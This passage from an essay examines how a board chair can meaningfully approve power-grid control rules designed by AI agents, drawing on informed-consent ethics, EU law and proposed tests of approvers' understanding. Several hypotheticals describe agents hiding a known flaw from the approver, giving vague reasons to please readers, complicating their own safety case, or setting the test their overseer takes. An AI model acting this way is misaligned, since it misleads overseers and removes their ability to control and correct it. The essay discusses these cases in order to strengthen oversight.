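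If the board's policy is to install any design that passes, the checker's result determines the decision at the final meeting, just as a second team of engineers' advice would if the chair always followed it. But the chair would have exercised her judgement earlier, when the board chose the requirement, and different designs would have passed under a different requirement. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a similar change in mathematics, where mathematicians are shifting their trust from referees to Lean but people still have to decide which questions are worth asking.

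The chair would have much less say if the agents had also written the requirement. If she learned that a design had passed 40 formal checks, none of which she had chosen or could explain, she would be little better off than the Martians with Simon. She would know that the design had some property, but not whether it was one she cared about. So an approver who verifies a design without understanding it can have real authority, but only over what her requirement covers, and only if she understands the requirement well enough that she could have rejected a bad one.

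### Which decisions have a requirement to check

Some decisions have no requirement that a checker could use, and most have one for only part of what matters.

| Decision | What a checker could confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a theorem | Every step follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant |
| Installing control rules | No line exceeds its limit in the model of the grid | Whether the limit is right and the model fits the grid |
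| Adopting a computer program | It never sends a password unprotected | Whether it does what its users need |
| Publishing an experiment | The code reproduces the reported numbers | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Sentencing a prisoner | The sentence is within the legal range | Whether it is just |

The first rows are more favourable because people can specify most of what they want exactly and in advance, which they often can't do in research. Agents wrote two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, with code that reproduced the results. The human reviewers still rejected both, one because the agent had tried too few signals to support its conclusion. Nobody had specified how many would be enough, and a number chosen beforehand might have been wrong.

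A board can sometimes make a decision checkable by settling a disputed question first. For example, it could replace "treat districts fairly in a shortage", which is too vague to check, with "no district loses power for more than four hours while another has lost none". The members would have to argue about whether that is what fairness means, but they could do so without understanding any of the power system's settings.

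## How much understanding is enough, and how to test for it

The chair of the grid operator's board understands parts of the new control rules, and nobody could expect her to understand all of them before the vote. The board needs a threshold for how much she must understand and a way to test whether she meets it. Doctors have argued about both for decades, because they may not operate on a patient who has no idea what she is agreeing to.

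### What a patient has to understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual standard, that consent is informed if the doctor has made full disclosures and the patient fully understands them. Another encyclopedia entry, also called *Informed Consent*, limits both requirements to the material risks and benefits, meaning those a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. A patient with a hernia would have to know that the repair might cause lasting pain and that she could wait instead, but not how the surgeon will place the stitches.

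Many people agree to take part in clinical trials without understanding important facts about them. In 2015, Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of trial participants. About 76 percent understood that they could leave at any time, 67 percent understood the risks and side effects, and 52 percent understood that chance would decide which treatment they received. When asked to name a risk, 55 percent could name at least one. These figures had not improved in thirty years.

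Millum and Bromwich (2021) point out in *Informed Consent* that, on the standard view, participants who lacked this understanding did not validly consent. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, quoted by the University at Buffalo, says malpractice would be widespread if this view were right. He adds that if no practicable reform could make everyone understand, requiring understanding would rule out valuable treatment and research.

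That is a reason to want a lower threshold, but consent that meets it must still serve its purpose. Millum and Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a modest threshold is enough. They think that for her consent to be valid, a patient has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to.

They still expect doctors to disclose much more. Bromwich and Millum observe in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that research rules commonly assume doctors must disclose information because participants must understand it. In their view, disclosure instead exists to prevent the person asking for consent from illegitimately controlling the decision. A surgeon who hides a relevant risk takes that kind of control. If he explains the risk properly but the patient doesn't understand it, he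 hasn't controlled her decision illegitimately, and her consent can still be valid.

One objection is that a patient must also understand whatever affects her own interests. Suppose a singer agrees to an operation without realising that it could damage her voice. Millum and Bromwich reply that when such facts affect whether consent is valid, it is for some reason other than a duty to understand them. The singer's consent might be invalid because the surgeon knew her profession and didn't mention the risk.

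Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to put less emphasis on technical disclosure and to make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. She is concerned about inequality, because a patient who reads poorly gains little from a complete disclosure form.

The chair easily meets Millum and Bromwich's threshold. She knows that she is voting, how to vote no, and that a yes would replace the control rules. But their threshold suits a person who gives up her own right. The chair is protecting other people, and she can meet the threshold without being able to protect them. Their account of disclosure is more useful to her. If the agents knew about the heatwave flaw and left it out, they controlled her vote, however well she understood their two pages. Australian courts take a similar view of departments that leave material facts out of a minister's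 brief.

### Asking people to say it back

Many clinics check understanding by "teach-back". The doctor asks the patient to explain in her own words what will happen and what could go wrong, re-explains whatever she got wrong, and asks again. The doctor learns more this way than by asking "Do you understand?", to which most people say yes.

Asking patients to repeat information back can improve their understanding only slightly. In 2010, Fink and colleagues published a randomised trial with more than 500 patients awaiting surgery at American veterans' hospitals. Those who repeated the information back scored about 71 percent on a comprehension test, compared with 68 percent for the others.

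Teach-back works best for detecting when a person has missed something she was told. People can repeat an explanation without being able to use it, so a harder test would be to ask about a case the explanation did not cover, such as a shortage when the batteries are already empty.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

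The article does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Understanding a system's capacities and limitations is different from understanding each of its decisions. A radiologist may know that a system reads adults' X-rays well and children's badly, but not why it flagged the image in front of her. That knowledge can help her tell the system's correct readings from its mistakes, because she will be more careful with children's images. It won't help her catch a mistake on an adult's image that looks like the ones the system read correctly.

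The duty to interpret output correctly requires more understanding, but it is unclear how much more. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the proposed Act required competent overseers without stating what qualifications they needed, and gave little guidance on what made oversight effective. The final Act likewise requires overseers to have "necessary competence, training and authority" but does not require an examination to test for them.

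It may not cover the grid operator's agents. The Act treats AI safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, but these agents only designed settings, which an ordinary control system would apply.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions. The paper adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: overseers need a means of intervening, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The information condition requires more than knowing the system's limits.

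The paper also quotes a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that gives reason to doubt that overseers can always meet this standard. She pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She thought the operator could judge only whether the machine's decisions seemed acceptable, and called the full task impossible.

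The EDPS recommends training overseers in what a system can and cannot do, with examples of its failures. It warns that explanations tend to describe routine cases, so they can leave people falsely confident in the unusual cases where oversight matters most. It also wants outside auditors to examine how much people rely on a system's advice. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. It isn't possible to tell from that rate alone whether the tool is good or officers accept its recommendations without thinking.

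### Four things to understand and five ways to show it

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a much more detailed threshold. Whoever approves an AI system would write a statement that she understands enough to make the decision, and support it with evidence that others can challenge. The statement would cover four objects.

- **The decision:** what it is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
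- **The choice of frame:** why she is deciding this question and not another one.
- **The system in its setting:** what it consists of, and where and with whom it will operate.
- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that it is safe enough.

For each object, she has to show five abilities. The questions in the table are ones that an engineer might put to the chair.

| Ability | What it involves | A question for the chair |
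|---|---|---|
| Reason | Tracing how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why would 10,000 simulated failures support a claim about real ones? |
| Explain | Telling the story in her own words to someone who questions it | Why does cutting off the harbour early protect the rest of the city? |
| Predict | Saying what would happen if something changed | What if the batteries are empty when a line fails? |
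| Challenge | Finding weaknesses in the case | Where is the error that an engineer planted in this analysis? |
| Revise | Saying how the case would have to change to support the decision | If the simulator proves unreliable, which claims survive? |

She does not have to work everything out herself. For each part of the case, she states whether she relies on direct grasp, meaning that she can reconstruct, explain and defend the part, or on warranted deference. When she defers, she still has to know what the part contributes to the case and say why she trusts the people who produced it.

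Deference can fail when there is no one to defer to. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. One proposed safeguard was so new that nobody had experience with it. The team noted that deference could not make up for that, because there was no established practice to rely on.

Four people worked on this case for 12 weeks, some playing the experts and some the decision-maker. They devised tests for most of the abilities. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. She passes if the colleague can then restate the hazards and she never falls back on "the case says so". In another, an expert prepares six changes to the system that the decision-maker hasn't seen, and she predicts their effects. At least five of her predictions must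 be correct or well reasoned. She also has to find two or three errors planted in a plausible document, without knowing how many there are.

Nobody has taken these tests. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the tests are practical or measure understanding well, and their trial involved no real decision-makers. In some of the tests, the decision-maker would grade herself. The pass marks are also untested. If each of the six secret changes came with a yes-or-no question, someone who guessed would get at least five right about one time in nine. Someone who always predicted "no blackout" would do better, unless the examiner chose cases where blackouts were common.

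The trial was encouraging in one respect: writing their statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. One member was wary because the argument seemed complete, and wrote that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to look for an awkward fact that someone has played down.

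### A register for the grid board

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not fully understand. For each item, she records how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If it does, she has to fill the gap, find good grounds to defer to someone else, or decline to decide; otherwise, she can leave the gap. In the trial, one team member could not say where the case's safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from, and recorded that the decision depended on knowing this.

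The chair's register might look like this a week before the vote.

| Item | How well she grasps it | Does her vote depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers lose power first | Partly | Yes | Asks for a list of streets and essential services, and judges it herself |
| How the settings produce that order | Its role only | No, if somebody tests the results | Records the gap and leaves it |
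| Whether the simulator behaves like the real grid | Its role only | Yes | Defers to the control-room engineers, who compared it with ten past failures |
| What happens when two things go wrong at once | Not at all | Yes | Won't vote yes until the engineers have tested it |
| Whether batteries would be a better solution | Partly | Yes | Asks for a comparison of cost and outages |
| How the agents' underlying model works | Not at all | No | Records the gap and leaves it |

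The table is more useful to the board than a general statement that the chair is satisfied, because a colleague can dispute any line of it. It also gives the chair a definite reason to postpone the vote.

The column on whether her vote depends on an item is difficult because she can't tell whether a gap in her understanding is harmless without knowing something about what she is missing. She can ignore how the settings work only if the engineers test the results under the right conditions, and choosing those conditions may require somebody who knows the settings.

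Barrett and colleagues suggest searching for gaps with a fixed list of prompts, as safety engineers do for chemical plants. The decision-maker takes each claim in turn and asks, for example, whether anything in it is merely assumed or only partly covered. If the chair applied "assumed" to the agents' two pages, she might notice that the page on heatwaves is written as if every line were working. This is the most dangerous gap in the explanation, and she could find it without reading any settings.

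Some gaps leave no trace in the text, so this search won't find them all. An independent engineer should check the items on which the chair wrote "no", because a wrong "yes" only wastes some of the company's time, while nobody looks any further after a wrong "no".

### When the agent would have chosen differently

Barrett's tests examine the person who approves. Lumbroso, writing in October 2026, would also examine the record that the agent gives her. His criterion is that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that someone else can test it. The record should also contain the options, the choice, the reason for it, and how confident the agent is and why.

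He illustrates this with a decision about how a mobile app should keep people logged in. An agent chooses digital passes that the service accepts without looking anything up, rather than a central list that the service checks on every request. Its stated reason is that such passes are the normal method on phones. It adds that the central list would be the better choice if a security review required the service to be able to cancel someone's access immediately.

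In Lumbroso's test of such a record, someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts what the agent would choose if a particular detail were different. Then the same version of the model does the original task twice more without the record, once unchanged and once with the new detail. For the login decision, the reader should predict a different choice if the security review requires immediate cancellation, and the same choice if only the app's colours change.

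| | The agent changes its choice | The agent keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader predicted a change** | The stated condition seems to matter | The stated condition may be decoration |
| **The reader predicted no change** | Something missing from the record may matter | The choice is as stable as the record implied |

A wrong prediction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the record is false, because the agent may be inconsistent. Testers can check for inconsistency by running each version several times.

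The rerun makes the test harder to cheat because the agent wrote its record before anyone had chosen which detail to change, so it could not tailor its reasons to the result. Without a rerun, an agent that has learned to please readers might convince them with reasons vague enough to fit anything it might do. If the operator's tree-cutting agent wrote that it would have accepted the rejected firm with insurance, the manager can add insurance to the bid and run the agent again. He can also reverse the order of the bids, which should not change the decision.

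Lumbroso has proposed this test but not yet run it, although he has more than a thousand records from about seventy projects to try it on. He audited ten conditions that people and agents had written in real use, and all ten had the same flaw: they stated what reversing the decision would require, such as a week's work, instead of what would justify reversing it.

Even a perfect score would show only that the record predicts the agent's choices, not that the choices are good. An agent that truthfully recorded a bad criterion for ranking designs would pass, but the chair could see the criterion and object to it.

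Approvers could meet the same demand. Before the meeting, the chair could write down what would make her vote no. If she can't think of anything, she has good reason to suspect that her approval is ceremonial. Lumbroso describes a case in Virginia where judges faced no such demand. A box on a cover sheet recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders, and judges could follow or ignore it without giving a reason. In a 2024 study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso argues that requiring reasons would have given others something to check. He doesn't claim that it would have narrowed the gap, and he accepts that people can invent reasons afterwards.

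### Keeping approvers able to judge

An approver who passes a test this year may fail it next year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automated systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them, because people who mostly watch get little practice. They propose remedies intended to preserve those skills.

Some measures apply at the moment of decision. The approver records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes her less likely to be swayed by it. At important steps, the software prompts her to state what evidence would change her mind or what assumption her approval rests on. It also handles routine checks automatically and groups related actions, so that she can focus on what needs judgement.

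Employers can also have experts regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between jobs. They can bar people from approving work they would profit from approving, and drop targets that reward speed. These measures could maintain a control engineer's skills, but they would help the chair less because she has never designed control rules and has no such skill to maintain. Mitchell and colleagues also say that employers should give the role to people with the expertise to evaluate the output, which here would mean having an engineer work alongside her.

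They would also plant known errors in agents' work to see whether approvers catch them. Airports already test screeners in a similar way. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted them.

Planted errors measure discrimination directly if the approver also sees work known to be sound. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Suppose an engineer judges 20 designs with planted flaws and 20 sound ones, and accepts 8 of the flawed designs and 18 of the sound ones. Her discrimination is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This estimate is rough, because accepting 8 of 20 flawed designs is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. A board that votes on two designs a year could never collect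 enough real cases, so its members would have to judge practice cases between meetings. Those cases would include only flaws that somebody had thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against them. People may also learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

### Whether higher stakes call for more understanding

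It seems obvious that approving a power grid's control rules takes more understanding than approving a lunch order. One way to justify this is to compare the cost of learning more with the harm it could prevent. Suppose the design has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage, and another month's study would halve the chance of approving the design with that flaw. The study would save $1 million on average, so it is worth doing if the delay costs $300,000. In a one-district trial, where the same flaw could do only $2 million of damage, the study would save $20,000 on average, which would not justify the same delay.

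A board that can't understand enough to make a large decision can therefore sometimes make a smaller one instead. Barrett's team first asked whether the company should let the agent write code for its robots, and found that they couldn't justify it. So they asked instead whether the company should keep investing in safeguards, a decision it could reverse later.

The board could restore the old rules within an hour of a blackout, but it could not undo the effects of its vote, such as spoiled food and missed dialysis. A trial also tests the new rules only under the conditions that occur during it, so six mild months in one district would not reveal the heatwave flaw.

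In medical ethics, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the riskier a patient's choice is, the more capable she must be of making it. Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, even though both answer the same question. This result is much more uncomfortable when a patient is deciding about her own body than when an approver is acting for others. While the present rules work, the chair needs to understand less to vote no than to vote yes, because a mistaken no leaves customers roughly where they are. If the present rules were likely to fail next summer, she would need good reasons for either vote.

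Higher stakes don't make a design easier to understand, however. If the threshold rises beyond what anyone could learn, it becomes a ban, and Dougherty's worry about losing valuable treatments applies to grids too. Above that point, the board must rely on independent tests, formal verification or a smaller decision for protection.

### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Barrett and colleagues expect that the understanding behind the most critical decisions will be spread across many people and documents. A chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain deserves her trust.

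A second reviewer can help. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which another person checks each critical decision, either after the first reviewer or at the same time without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Suppose two reviewers, like Approver B, each accept 94 percent of sound proposals and 40 percent of unsound ones, and a proposal needs a yes from both. If their mistakes are unrelated, they accept about 88 percent of sound proposals and 16 percent of unsound ones, which raises discrimination from about 0.54 to 0.72. If the second reviewer just follows the first, discrimination stays at 0.54.

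It also stays there if both have the same blind spot, so the board needs people who know different things. Laux recommends collective decisions as one safeguard against fallible overseers, but the EDPS, discussing his proposal, notes that deciding collectively doesn't guarantee greater competence.

People who know different things still have to put them together. One engineer may know that hot lines sag and carry less power, and another may know that the new rules push extra power through the harbour line when its neighbour fails. Either of them could be sure that the design is safe. The group understands the danger only if somebody combines the two facts. An examiner could test for that by asking all of them together what happens when a line fails on the hottest day of the year. If they can work out the answer by questioning each other, it doesn't matter that none of them could have done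 it alone.

What the group understands also has to affect the vote. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements, and its own external advisers had no power to change how the algorithm was used. An operator could likewise employ engineers who understood every danger and still install the flawed rules. The board could prevent this by giving the engineers a right to raise their objections directly with board members before the vote.

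### Who sets the test

Suppose the agents offer to prepare the chair for the meeting. They teach her for two hours, then ask her twenty questions, and she answers them all correctly. If their explanation leaves out the heatwave flaw, their questions probably will too. She would have passed whether the design was sound or flawed, so her score shows that she learned what the agents taught her but gives no reason to think the design is sound.

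Barrett and colleagues consider how an AI system could interfere with its own approval, for example by making the case too complicated to follow or creating pressure to accept it. They say that when a system takes part in its own safety review, the reviewers have to ask how much weight to give the documents it produced as evidence. They also propose that decision-makers defend the case without automated help, so that an agent can't supply the answers.

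Letting the agents coach the chair is a smaller problem than letting them examine her. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, and schools accept an exam result as evidence of what a pupil knows even though her teacher prepared her for it, as long as the teacher had not seen the questions. The agents could teach the chair, and one of the operator's engineers could then test her on six failures that the agents had not used as examples. The engineer would also need to get the correct answers from a source independent of the agents. If the answers came from the agents' own simulator, and it contained the wrong capacity for a line, the chair could get full marks by learning that error.

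The engineer should ask about the items the chair wrote that her vote depends on, such as the loss of a line during a heatwave. If the board were considering the flawed design, a well-coached chair would predict that the power would stay on, but an independent simulation would show a citywide blackout. The board would discover the flaw through her wrong answer.
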